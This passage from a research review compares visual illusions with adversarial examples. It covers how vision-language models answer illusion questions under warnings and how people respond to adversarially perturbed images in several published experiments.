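from the normal and reversed drawings together. If a model gives 60 answers for the illusion's side, 10 for the other side and 30 for "same", D is 60/70, or 0.86. A model that always answers "top" gets 0.5, because reversing the drawing moves the illusion to the other side. Haiku without thinking scored 0.55, so its choices barely depended on the misleading elements, although it gave the illusion answer in 71% of all cases. Sonnet scored 1.00 on the Müller-Lyer lines, with and without thinking.

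The other 12 illusions have yes/no questions, so Watanabe subtracted the share of illusion answers on the control drawings from the share on the illusions. In the Hering illusion, straight lines look bowed when they cross a fan of other lines. The models never called the lines in the control drawings bowed, and Sonnet with thinking still had a difference of 0.89 when the truth was stated.

The results for other figures failed this test. In the Kanizsa triangle, three discs, each with a slice missing, make people see a triangle that isn't drawn. Watanabe turned the slices outwards in the control drawings so that people don't see a triangle, but the models reported one in 90% to 100% of cases. They also reported movement in control versions of two figures that seem to move. They probably recognised the general layout of these figures and gave the usual answer for it.

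Responses to the false statement are further evidence that some of the other answers came from the drawing. On control drawings, Sonnet's side choices followed the statement 84% of the time. On the illusions, where the statement always favoured the side opposite to the illusion's, at least 81% of side choices followed the illusion. This evidence is weaker for Haiku without thinking, because on control drawings it tended to choose the side the statement had not named.

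### Why the warning helped and the name did not

On questions about appearance, only the warning reduced the share of illusion answers, and the reduction was largest when the models could reason before answering. Telling the models that the picture was an illusion, what kind of illusion it was, or its name did not reduce the share.

Watanabe does not explain this, but the warning probably changed how the models interpreted the question. A request not to be fooled implies that the illusory answer is a mistake and that the questioner wants to know what is physically true. The name "Müller-Lyer" implies neither and, if anything, gives a model more reason to answer that one line looks longer, since the name refers to that effect.

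When Sonnet still picked a side after the warning, it followed the illusion 86% of the time with thinking off and 93% with it on. The warning therefore seems to have made Sonnet answer "same" more often, rather than making the drawing less misleading.

The models might also answer "same" more often after a warning because they are more cautious. Testing warnings about adversarial perturbations only on attacked images has the same problem. The control drawings with a real 10% difference could show whether caution is the cause. "Same" is wrong for these drawings, so if accuracy fell after the warning, the models were just becoming more cautious. Watanabe asked all eight questions about them but reports accuracy only for the neutral question, where Sonnet got at least 99% right.

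Someone who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines and still reports that one looks longer is describing their experience correctly. An illusion answer about appearance is therefore not necessarily an error, so the 71% to 89% in the table are not error rates. The drop to 13% or less on the factual question does not measure how many errors the models corrected, because they were answering a different question. That question did not mention an illusion, so the models did not need a warning to answer it correctly.

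It is also unclear whether the models answered by examining the lines. The textbook answer, such as "the two lines are equal", is correct for every normal and reversed drawing, so a model could recognise the figure and repeat that answer. The drawings with a real difference don't rule this out, because they have no misleading elements. A better test would use Müller-Lyer figures in which one line is 10% longer, so that a memorised "same" would be wrong.

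Watanabe accepts that the answers about appearance may also come from learning how people describe illusions. The study has no human participants for comparison, and both models come from one developer. But it shows that a vision-language model can give separate answers about how a picture looks and what is true, which an ordinary classifier can't do because it has only one output.

### Adversarial images shown to people

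Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed adversarial images to 38 participants in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They computed the perturbations on ten networks, each with an added layer that imitates the blurring of the human eye, and used a budget of 32/255, four times the common 8/255. Each image appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of high-contrast patterns that cut short visual processing. The participants then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

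A perturbation could cause errors simply by making the picture harder to see. To control for this, the researchers also showed images with the same perturbation added upside down. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that the error rate in this experiment was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the adversarial perturbation than with the flipped one (95% confidence interval).

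Elsayed and colleagues also showed people pictures for which both choices were wrong, such as an aeroplane altered towards "dog" when the choices were "cat" and "dog". Participants chose the targeted class more than half the time, so the perturbation did more than blur the picture.

With no time limit, people generally saw the original class. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that longer viewing may help because the brain can send signals back from later stages of processing to earlier ones, which the attacked networks cannot do. But they also note that people with unlimited time might be vulnerable to other attacks, and that perturbations computed on these networks may not transfer to them. Veerabadran and colleagues later repeated the cat and dog task without a time limit. The error rate was still slightly higher with the adversarial perturbation (13.5%) than with the flipped one (8.9%), possibly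 because the adversarial perturbation covered useful parts of the animal.

Veerabadran and colleagues then tested smaller perturbations with unlimited viewing time. In one experiment, participants compared two altered versions of the same photograph, for example of an omelette, and chose the one that looked more like a cat. One version had been perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards a different class. When the perturbations were limited to 2/255, people chose the "cat" version 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A network not used to compute the attack chose it 85.3% of the time.

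The 52% result, from 389 participants, is statistically reliable, but it doesn't mean that anyone mistook an omelette for a cat. When participants classified single images, they made few errors even at 16/255. The experiment shows that people are slightly sensitive to the patterns that mislead networks, which fits the view of Ilyas and colleagues that these patterns carry real information about the classes.

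Perturbations from an adversarially trained network can have much larger effects. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed people images for 200 milliseconds, with no pattern afterwards, and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. They limited the perturbation's ℓ2 norm to 30, with each colour value scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the image, a perturbation of that size would change every value by about 20/255.

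About 90% of answers no longer named the original animal. When the researchers designed perturbations to make people see a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect. In further tests, lengthening the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds did little to help people recognize the original animal.

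Many of these images are not adversarial examples in the sense used in this report, because a person no longer gives them the original label. Like some of the images that fooled Bartoldson and colleagues' robust classifier, they now look like something else. A person who learns that such an image was originally a picture of a dog might still not see a dog in it.

### What the participants knew

None of these three studies varied whether people knew the images were altered. Veerabadran and colleagues asked all of their online participants to use their own perceptual judgement and told them that a machine would do the same task.

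Zhou and Firestone (2019) come closest to such a comparison in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. They told participants that a machine had labelled some pictures in surprising ways, and asked them to guess the labels with no time limit. The first experiment used 48 meaningless patterns that a network had labelled as familiar objects. When participants chose between the network's label and a random one, they picked the network's label 74% of the time.

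A later version used the same pictures and let people choose from all 48 labels. In the group asked to guess the machine's answer, 88% of people agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. In a second group, which was told nothing about a machine and asked only "What is this?", 90% did. Knowing that a machine had misread the pictures therefore made almost no difference to how people labelled them. But these pictures had no correct label, so the result is weak evidence about whether such knowledge would help people resist an attack.

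Other researchers doubt that the agreement means much. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) found that agreement was weak and varied greatly from person to person and from image to image. They concluded that participants had made educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. When they controlled for the choice of images and labels, agreement fell almost to chance.

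Researchers could test the effect of awareness directly by repeating the brief-viewing experiment and warning half of the participants that some pictures contain a pattern meant to make a cat look like a dog. They would also need to include clean pictures, since people who expect a trick might call real dogs cats. The warning would have worked if it raised accuracy on altered pictures without lowering it on clean ones. No prompt has clearly achieved this for a model under a strong perturbation attack.

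### Whether an illusion is a kind of adversarial example

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) reject the comparison between illusions and adversarial examples in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* An attacker can make an ordinary network output almost any class by adding a tiny perturbation to almost any photograph. An illusion depends on a special arrangement, such as the fins on the Müller-Lyer lines, and nobody knows how to add one to an arbitrary photograph so that people see whatever the designer chooses.

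They made a standard ResNet-50 label a photograph of bananas as a crocodile, using a perturbation budget of 0.01 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.5/255. Their "crocodile conjecture" is that no perturbation of this size will make a person mistake the bananas for a crocodile, given at least 100 to 200 milliseconds to view the picture. They acknowledge that this is unproven and invite others to refute it.

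None of the experiments with people does so. Wichmann and Geirhos point out that Elsayed and colleagues used similar pairs of classes and showed pictures so briefly that people were right only about 75% of the time even on unaltered ones. Gaziv and colleagues' perturbations worked across quite different animals but were about eight times as large in the ℓ2 norm as the crocodile test allows. Veerabadran and colleagues' 2/255 perturbations were small enough but shifted choices by only two percentage points.

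In the opinion piece *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, Borji (2022) adds that illusions take skill to design, while an attacker can often fool a network with a single gradient step. He also argues that a few harmless illusions are a tradeoff for human vision's great reliability elsewhere. His first point is weaker than it looks because researchers can compute a network's gradients but not a brain's. Gaziv and colleagues used a robust network as a substitute for the brain and automatically found perturbations that were effective on people. Still, the size of those perturbations supports Borji's broader claim that people are much harder to fool.

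Zhou and Firestone suggest a different comparison, with seeing a dog in a cloud. People can do this without taking the cloud for a dog, because they distinguish what a thing resembles from what it appears to be. A classifier has to choose the best label from its list, so it can't express this distinction. On this view, some of its strange answers are closer to "this resembles a bagel" than to "this is a bagel". This explanation works for meaningless patterns, but less well for an attacked photograph of a cat that the classifier labels "dog", since the correct label was available.

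These objections seem right about the images, so illusions do not show that people suffer from adversarial examples. Illusions do show, more narrowly, that a system can have correct information about an error while the process that produces the error continues unchanged. Someone who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines still sees them as unequal, but can answer correctly by reporting the ruler's result instead of how the lines look.

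Illusions also make this kind of correction unusually easy. Once people learn that the two lines form a length illusion, they can guess that the lines are equal. They can also cover the misleading fins with their fingers, much as *PatchCleanser* masks a sticker. Neither method works against a perturbation spread over the whole picture.
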